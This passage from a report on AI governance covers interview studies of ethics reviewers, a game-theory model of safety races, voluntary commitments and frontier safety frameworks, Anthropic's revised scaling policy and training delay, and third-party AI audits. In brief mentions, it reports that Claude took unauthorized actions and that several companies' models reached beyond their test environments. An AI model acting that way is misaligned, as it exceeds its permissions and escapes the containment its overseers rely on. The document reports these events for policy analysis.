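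Since OpenAI reorganised in 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the reorganisation, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions and can halt the release of a model. Committee members are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when making such decisions.

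The committee therefore has a less drastic option than dismissing the chief executive. It also has members who don't vote on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would join its board and the committee, and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear what the company's directors plan while keeping some distance from commercial decisions, but he has to work through the Foundation to stop a plan. How much power this arrangement gives the committee depends on whether its members would halt a valuable model and whether the company's staff would accept the decision.

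### What reviewers say about their work

Most launches never reach a board. Ethics staff and product teams settle them, and researchers have learned about these negotiations mainly through interviews.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their core business. Many of them worked in data analysis or cyber security.

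Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their co-workers were generally friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted advice that would delay a launch. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a product. One director, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

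Product teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained the model, when little time remained to change it. In McCormack and colleagues' study, 13 of the 15 participants described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some departments thought another department should make sure they complied with the rules.

Reviewers also struggled to prove that a product would do harm. One of Ali and colleagues' participants had interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team was supposed to find evidence strong enough to convince the company that it would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong. His team also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ethics staff with little formal authority depend on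 personal relationships, and a reorganisation can break those up even if nobody intends to weaken ethical review.

Many product teams wanted clear rules. Engineers who learned about fairness-testing tools would ask what score they needed, "Is it 80%? 85%?", and the ethics staff often had no answer. This is the problem Mittelstadt identified, and it weakens reviewers because they can't easily block a launch for failing a standard that nobody has set.

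### Why the risk falls on individuals

Ali and colleagues' main finding is that individuals who raise concerns bear the risk themselves. If the rules require a committee to approve every sensitive product, a refusal is part of the committee's job. Without such a rule, an employee who wants to stop a launch has to make trouble on her own for colleagues whose promotions may depend on it. If she succeeds, everyone sees the delay without seeing the harm it prevented.

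One participant had started his company's ethics work and then left. He expected to eventually find a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower, and he saw no protection if he did. Another said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Several thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

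In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, 14 of the 26 practitioners worked on responsible AI alone and 11 did it outside their official jobs. Volunteers found it hard to get credit for this work in performance reviews, and some risked their careers by doing it. When the researchers submitted their paper a year later, some participants had left their organisations, for reasons not given in the paper.

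Employees can also have a financial reason to stay silent. Participants in McCormack and colleagues' study said bonuses often depended on meeting company objectives such as getting systems certified, so employees gained by making sure a system passed. Some participants had noticed bias but felt unable to act because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed such concerns before.

These studies are better at explaining how reviews fail than at showing how often they do. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks and referrals. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The interviews may therefore have missed some of the worst experiences, and may also have missed reviewers who were content and had less to say. Most of the evidence comes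 from the people who gave the advice, and a product manager might remember the same advice as late and vague. But the three studies took place at different times and partly in different countries, and all describe people who were expected to prevent harm without the authority to do it.

### Ethics suppression

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes the term "ethics suppression" for when a company has formal ethical oversight that has little practical effect on its decisions. This can happen without anyone censoring the reviewers or opposing ethics. The reviewers keep their titles and meetings but lose influence, usually because the company is under pressure to release products quickly.

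Frimpong describes five mechanisms:

- Reduced escalation capacity, where reviewers lack the power to challenge or change a decision.
- Temporal compression, where faster development leaves too little time for review.
- Strategic prioritisation, where speed and technical leadership push ethical concerns aside.
- Organisational fragmentation, where engineers, lawyers, policy staff and product managers each handle part of the oversight and nobody is clearly responsible for it.
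- Institutional visibility without operational authority, where a company's public reports feature its ethics work prominently but the people who do it have little say.

All five might happen to our reviewer. The company could remove her right to refer a tool to the board, cut her review from three weeks to two days, tell managers that beating a rival matters most, and divide her duties among three departments, while still praising her work in its annual report.

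Ethics washing differs from suppressing ethics because it concerns whether a company means what it says. A company can sincerely set up a review office and still suppress ethics if the office loses its influence once a delay becomes expensive. Frimpong therefore recommends judging oversight by whether it can affect decisions under pressure, and suggests minimum testing periods and protected time for resolving concerns.

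The evidence for the concept is thin. Frimpong worked alone from public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which contain little about private meetings. He chose these companies partly because they faced strong competition and had had public disputes over governance. Because he did not compare them with companies facing less competition, he cannot show that competition weakened their oversight. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, yet still concluded that Microsoft was at risk. It is therefore hard to say what evidence would count against his theory. The fifth mechanism also largely repeats the definition of ethics suppression. The concept is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a review office than as a finding about these four companies.

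### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

The best argument for internal reviewers is that they can act while a product is still easy to change. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study had good experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, because their suggestions could still change the project's direction. Sometimes the right advice was not to use AI for a feature. A regulator who first sees the product after launch can order a recall, but by then people may have lost jobs or loans because of it.

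Insiders also learn about products that may never be built. Axon's board members wrote that they could see what the company was "thinking about producing in the future" and used this knowledge to inform legislators and the public. According to Rakova and colleagues' interviews, volunteers in several companies investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release, and the results persuaded their employers to set up full-time teams.

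Reviewers with no veto can still persuade product teams. One of Ali and colleagues' participants rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Some participants in Rakova and colleagues' study asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out. In the hiring example, either approach might work, because an employer doesn't want to reject good applicants or get bad press for it.

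Persuasion is much harder when the fault is profitable and unlikely to become public. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that analysts in finance and insurance companies show leadership several versions of a model that trade profit against bias, and that leadership chooses mainly on profit. An internal reviewer could see what was wrong with the chosen version months before any customer did, but would still need the power to block it.

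## How voluntary promises hold up under competition

Even a manager who can block a launch may hesitate to do so if a rival is about to release a similar product. This pressure is especially strong among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no specific legal penalty for breaking them. A company that keeps a promise to spend two extra months on testing loses little if its rivals do the same, but it may lose customers to them if they don't.

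### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as a race between two developers for a large prize, such as dominance of a new market. Each developer either takes every safety precaution or skips them all. Skipping them saves money and makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability p the developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Developers that finish together share the prize.

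Suppose the prize is worth 10,000, the race takes 100 steps, and cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. (Han and colleagues use these values in most of their simulations.) Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Two reckless ones finish after about 67 rounds, which would give each of them 75 per round if nothing went wrong. With a 50% risk of disaster, they average 37.5. If only one developer is reckless, it wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round, and averages 75 once we allow for disasters. Leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way, a developer's average earnings per round are:

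| | Rival is safe | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is reckless | 75 | 37.5 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer earns more by being reckless. But if both are reckless, each earns 37.5 instead of 50.

The outcome changes with the level of risk. Two safe developers do better than two reckless ones when the extra speed doesn't make up for the chance of losing everything, which is when:

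p > 1 − 1/s

Safety needs a higher risk than this to prevail without help. Developers in the model copy whoever is doing better, and safety tends to spread only if it pays, on average, against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or reckless. A reckless developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it alongside a reckless one, which makes three half-prizes over the two cases. A safe developer wins only one half-prize, because it gets nothing against a reckless rival. Safety therefore prevails unaided only when:

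p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers earn more if they all take the risk, and above 78%, the danger is great enough to make them careful. Between the two, they tend to cut corners even though they would all do better by being safe.

The problem is easier to solve near the top of that range. At a risk of 70%, a reckless developer facing a safe rival averages 45, less than the 50 it would earn by being safe too. A developer that knows its rival is safe therefore has no reason to cheat, so reliable information about the rival might be enough. At 50%, a developer does better by cheating even if its rival is certain to be safe, so information alone won't help.

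In this model, making safety work faster does little to solve the problem. Even if skipping precautions made developers only 10% faster, the troublesome range would run from 9% to 70%, because a developer that finishes slightly ahead still takes the entire prize.

### How far the model applies

Some of the assumptions make safety look less rewarding than it may be. The prize is far larger than anything the developers earn during the race, and a sole winner takes all of it, whereas several AI companies now sell competing models. The safe developer also gets nothing when its reckless rival suffers a disaster, though a real company might gain the rival's customers. If the safe developer won the prize in that case, then at a risk of 50% it would average 50 per round against a reckless rival, compared with 37.5 if it were reckless too.

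The developers also never change course during a race. They face one rival at a time, although Han and colleagues report that a version with more players leads to the same broad conclusions.

Han and colleagues also judge what is best for everyone by the developers' own earnings. Their model therefore leaves out harm to anyone outside the race, which may make recklessness look better than it is. If customers or strangers bear part of the harm, as they do with a faulty hiring tool, the risk at which safety becomes best for society falls below 33%.

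### What a promise can do in the model

A regulator could punish every developer that skips precautions, which in the model means slowing that developer down. Han and colleagues found that this can do harm when the risk is low, because it discourages fast development that would have benefited developers as a group. To avoid this, the regulator would need to know the risk and the speed advantage beforehand, and both are hard to estimate while a technology is new. This objection is weaker where the public bears the harm, because some of the risk-taking that benefits developers is then bad for society.

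Han and colleagues propose letting a developer offer, before the race, to take every precaution if its rival agrees to do the same. If both agree, either can face punishment for cheating. A developer that refuses may take risks without punishment, but it gains no head start, because the most effective developers that make the offer stop being careful when a rival refuses.

Voluntary pledges worked well in the simulations. At low risk, most developers refused to pledge and took risks that benefited the group. At moderate risk, the most successful developers made the pledge, kept it and punished rivals that broke it. At high risk, developers were careful without any agreement.

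In the main simulations, the punishment cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. It worked whether the wronged rival or an outside institution imposed it. But if punishing a cheat slowed the punisher by the same amount, some developers that pledged and cheated survived. A milder penalty from the institution also did less to make developers act safely.

Defenders of self-regulation can point out that voluntary promises did better here than a blanket rule. Critics can reply that the promises worked because someone punished those who broke them, and that a typical voluntary commitment includes no punishment. Han and colleagues suggest that companies could use legal contracts, or that a cheat's reputation could suffer. Damage to reputation is the usual penalty in practice, and it depends on outsiders being able to find out who has broken a promise.

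### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The White House attached no penalties and set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

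Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They looked for evidence in material that the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

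The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had done what the indicator required. It does not prove the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. But secrecy can't fully explain the low scores on security, because at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator.

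High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no sound or image models and passed automatically. All 16 received credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, though the researchers could not tell whether members used the consortium to share information about risks.

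All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Companies may be keeping the promises that help them sell products and neglecting the others. However, the method favours promises that companies keep in public, so it could miss a company that gave its safety team a veto over launches without announcing it.

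The scores don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

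### Safety frameworks

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are documents stating which risks a frontier developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) evaluated the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December of that year. Six other companies had promised a framework but had not published it.

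The researchers, all then at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best available commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Competition therefore can't fully excuse weak frameworks, since at least one competitor had already made each of those stronger commitments. But no company had made all of them, and doing so might be a much greater burden than making any one.

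OpenAI scored 83% in Wang and colleagues' evaluation of the White House commitments and 33% in Stelling and colleagues' evaluation of company frameworks, largely because the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared young companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues also judged only what companies promise in their frameworks. A company may take more or less care than its framework requires. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

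The frameworks were particularly weak on independent oversight. Eight of the 12 did not provide for an executive responsible for risk, and only Anthropic's described such a post in detail. Seven did not mention internal audit of AI risks. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Only G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, had a well-defined risk committee of managers, and SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Most of these documents would give the reviewer in our hiring example little help in stopping a launch.

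Many companies also wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often didn't specify who would decide. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors' risk. If every company promises only to be no more dangerous than its rivals, they can all become more dangerous together without breaking their promises.

Some companies weakened their frameworks when they revised them. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded them in cyber-security evaluations. The final framework, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds. A company can have good reasons for dropping a threshold, such as discovering that the test was poor. But unless it explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it had such a reason or wanted to avoid a delay.

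### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic did explain its most important change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, originally included a promise to pause. In the wording PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describes a requirement to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic reaffirmed the commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024.

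The policy set conditions in advance that would require Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards, for instance if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic specified the first levels of safeguards in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for some of its models, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. In a post on its website, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop these protections, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement. This is evidence that a voluntary promise can change a company's conduct and that rivals may copy it. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and it doesn't show whether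 the company would have kept the promise if the protections had cost much more.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. The company explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the earlier version had required it to keep its own risks acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. It now feared that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive objecting to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

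In Han and colleagues' model, a safe developer with a reckless rival earns nothing. Anthropic described the same situation but acknowledged that it had not yet arisen. It withdrew its promise because it expected that keeping it would become too costly.

Anthropic also gave other reasons. It had hoped that clear danger thresholds would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed them. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

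Government action had also been slow, and some of the protections planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide alone. A RAND report describes the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have made the later requirements easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

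### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to publish regular reports on its risks and to grade its own progress towards safety goals it has made public, which it says are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own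 protections were at least as good. Neither promise covers a close rival that is neglecting safety, the situation in which the race model predicts the most trouble.

The second promise resembles the conditional pledge that succeeded in Han and colleagues' simulations, because Anthropic will be careful if its rivals are. But the rivals have agreed to nothing in return, and no one is responsible for punishing a breach. Anthropic also decides whether the conditions apply, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to be sure.

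Anthropic can change these promises too. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that appoints some of its members. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it makes the promises harder for others to rely on.

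*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments in February. Some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic could reply that it changed the policy openly, through its own procedure, and before the promise had forced it to pause. But employees, customers and legislators had reason to value the promise only because they expected Anthropic to keep it even when pausing would hurt its business, and a promise that a company can withdraw as that moment approaches gives them little protection.

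### The statement and the delay

Later in 2026, Anthropic paused training in some environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers that isolate its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

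In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also called for a slower pace across the industry and committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. A White House accord has since advocated similar steps for other developers. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. This is a serious obstacle to the race model's solution, which depends on rivals being free to make binding agreements.

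On 18 November 2026 critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that the center led the statement and that more than 1,000 people have signed it. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

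Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is a poor description. The critics are right that the company weakened its pledges, since it has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The timing of their statement also draws attention to a financial motive. The day after it appeared, Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion. A reputation for safety may be very valuable to a newly public company, so investors have good reason to want evidence from outside it.

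On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model would more reliably behave as intended. He says no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

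Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. So Anthropic accepted a real competitive disadvantage to improve safety, though no law required it and the company had already removed its general promise to pause. This is evidence that voluntary restraint is possible under competition, and it suggests that a company can behave better than its policy requires.

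But no outsider could have required the delay, and few can check what it involved. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for something else. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That may be right, but the public would then depend on an individual's willingness to take the risk. Rivals also can't infer much from the delay about what Anthropic will do next time, whereas a binding agreement would let them plan to slow down together.

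### Can competition improve safety?

Amodei thinks competition can also push companies to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

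The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits this account, although governments were also asking for them. But if companies copy the leader's good practices to avoid losing staff, they may also feel free to drop a promise once the leader has dropped it. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A company following this strategy therefore has both a safety argument and a commercial one for moving quickly, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one motivated a decision.

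He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then make a serious attempt to negotiate with China. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to keep racing, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

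## What outside audits add

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, but no outsider could confirm what it did with the time. A third-party audit, in which an independent body examines a company's systems or practices against a stated standard, can provide that kind of confirmation. People already give external audits more credit than internal ones, but an outside auditor deserves that credit only if it finds and reports problems that the company's own staff would miss or keep quiet about.

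### How an audit works

The employer whose software picks graduates for interview could hire an outside firm to audit it. They first need a standard, because without one the auditor can describe the software but cannot pass or fail it. The standard might require that the software select women at a rate at least 0.8 times the rate for men, and that a recruiter read the file of everyone it rejects.

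The employer then gives the auditor access to the tool, a year of its decisions, the applicants' recorded sex and ethnicity, and the recruiters. In testing, the auditor recalculates the ratio from the individual decisions instead of copying the employer's figure, and checks how long each rejected file stayed open. If recruiters closed most of these files within four seconds, nobody read them, a problem that an auditor who received only the monthly total of reviews would have missed.

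The auditor reports what it examined, what it left out and what it found. If the tool fails the audit, the employer might have to suspend it, or a certifier might withdraw a certificate. If failure has no consequence, the employer can ignore the outside auditor as easily as it ignored its own ethics reviewer.

Other industries have used outside audits for decades, in very different forms. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms. An audit's effect depends largely on who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who reads the result and what happens after a failed audit.

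### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. If a client pays $200,000 a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, a harsh report could cost the auditor $1 million in fees. The auditor loses nothing by being lenient unless someone later discovers what it missed.

Some of the best evidence on outside audits comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain factories there had to commission pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, picked at random. For these factories, a central scheme assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent engineers to repeat some measurements.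 In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new scheme were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of payment from that of the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than AI, because AI auditors may disagree about what to measure.

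A government might try to make auditors stricter by paying them for each fault they find. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn against these "bounty incentives" in *Both Eyes Open*, which models a market of private regulators that check whether AI companies meet government targets. Companies in this market learn which regulators are strict. A company with a strict regulator behaves safely, so the regulator finds no faults and earns no bounty.

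They recommend "vigilant incentives" instead, under which the government always pays the regulator unless it turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. Some invented figures show the difference. Let a strict auditor spend $60,000 on each audit and a lax one $20,000. All the strict auditor's clients are safe. All the lax auditor's clients are unsafe, and it catches one in five. The bounty is $200,000 per unsafe company, while the vigilant scheme pays $100,000 per audit and takes it back for a missed fault. If every missed fault eventually comes to light, the average profit per audit is:

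| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each fault found | −$60,000 | $20,000 |
| Fee unless the auditor missed a fault | $40,000 | $0 |

The bounty therefore rewards the auditor that lets companies misbehave. The vigilant scheme rewards the strict auditor, but only if the government learns about enough of the faults that auditors miss. If half of those faults stay hidden, the lax auditor also makes $40,000 per audit. To find them, somebody has to repeat some of the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, or investigate accidents and ask who approved the system.

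### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

An honest auditor can give a misleading verdict if the company shows it too little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Developers who give assessors more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers of a published assessment often can't tell whether the assessor softened or withheld bad news.

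Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting their model weights from thieves and their training methods from rivals. But companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a non-disclosure agreement.

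An audit with a narrow scope can also mislead readers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a few controls and then issues a favourable report, which customers may take as approval of the whole system. She adds that an evaluator that helped design the controls shouldn't be trusted to judge them without further scrutiny. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she knows the trade well but would also profit from stricter requirements.

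Only people who receive the report can act on it. If only the head of recruitment reads that the tool fails, he can ignore it. A director could order him to suspend the tool, a regulator could fine the employer, and a rejected applicant could use the report in a complaint. In Bovens's terms, the auditor here supplies the facts, and someone else has to act as the forum.

### New York City's test of compulsory audits

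New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using software to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Our employer's audit would show that its tool rarely selects Black women, which a comparison of men with women would not show. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, meaning the tool selects one group at half the rate of the most selected group, and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might break other laws against discrimination.

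For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use automated tools, and the law leaves employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it applies to them. An employer that uses software to rank candidates can conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters make the real decision. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance", because an investigator can't tell from it whether the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

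Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair, or employers with bad results stopped using them, which would count as a success for the law. But employers with bad results could also have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, and published nothing. Readers can't tell from the published audits which explanation is right, so the audits are poor evidence about hiring software in general.

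The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, which is a weak method when applicants may not know that software rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also tested the city's public helpline, and most of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

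The law created demand for bias audits and made a few results public. But its record suggests that requiring companies to hire an auditor achieves little when they decide whether the requirement applies to them and the regulator rarely checks. The city could fix both problems without changing the audits, for instance by making every large employer declare whether it uses a hiring tool and inspecting a random sample of those that say no.

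### Who counts as an auditor

A company that wants an audit also has to find someone competent to do it. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work. They surveyed 152 members of this group and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found that the field has no widely used standards and that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify. They warn that such claims can make harm worse, presumably because people become less careful when they hear them.

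They recommend compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and some form of accreditation for auditors. They also want auditors to involve the people a system is most likely to harm. An auditor of our hiring tool who spoke to disabled applicants might discover that a timed test excludes some of them, even though the employer's data contain nothing about disability. Many of the people surveyed would gain work from compulsory audits, but anyone can confirm that the standards are missing.

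Costanza-Chock and colleagues use "third-party" more strictly than most companies do, only for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine, such as journalists and university researchers. Under their definition, a consultant hired by the company is a second party. Auditors without a contract are harder for the company to influence but usually see much less, so its systems may need both kinds of audit.

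### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The largest American test of hired auditors is about to begin. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

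The document is very short. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has two pages, one of which holds the signatures. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Each company made four commitments:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that they don't break into computer systems.
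- It will empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- It will engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
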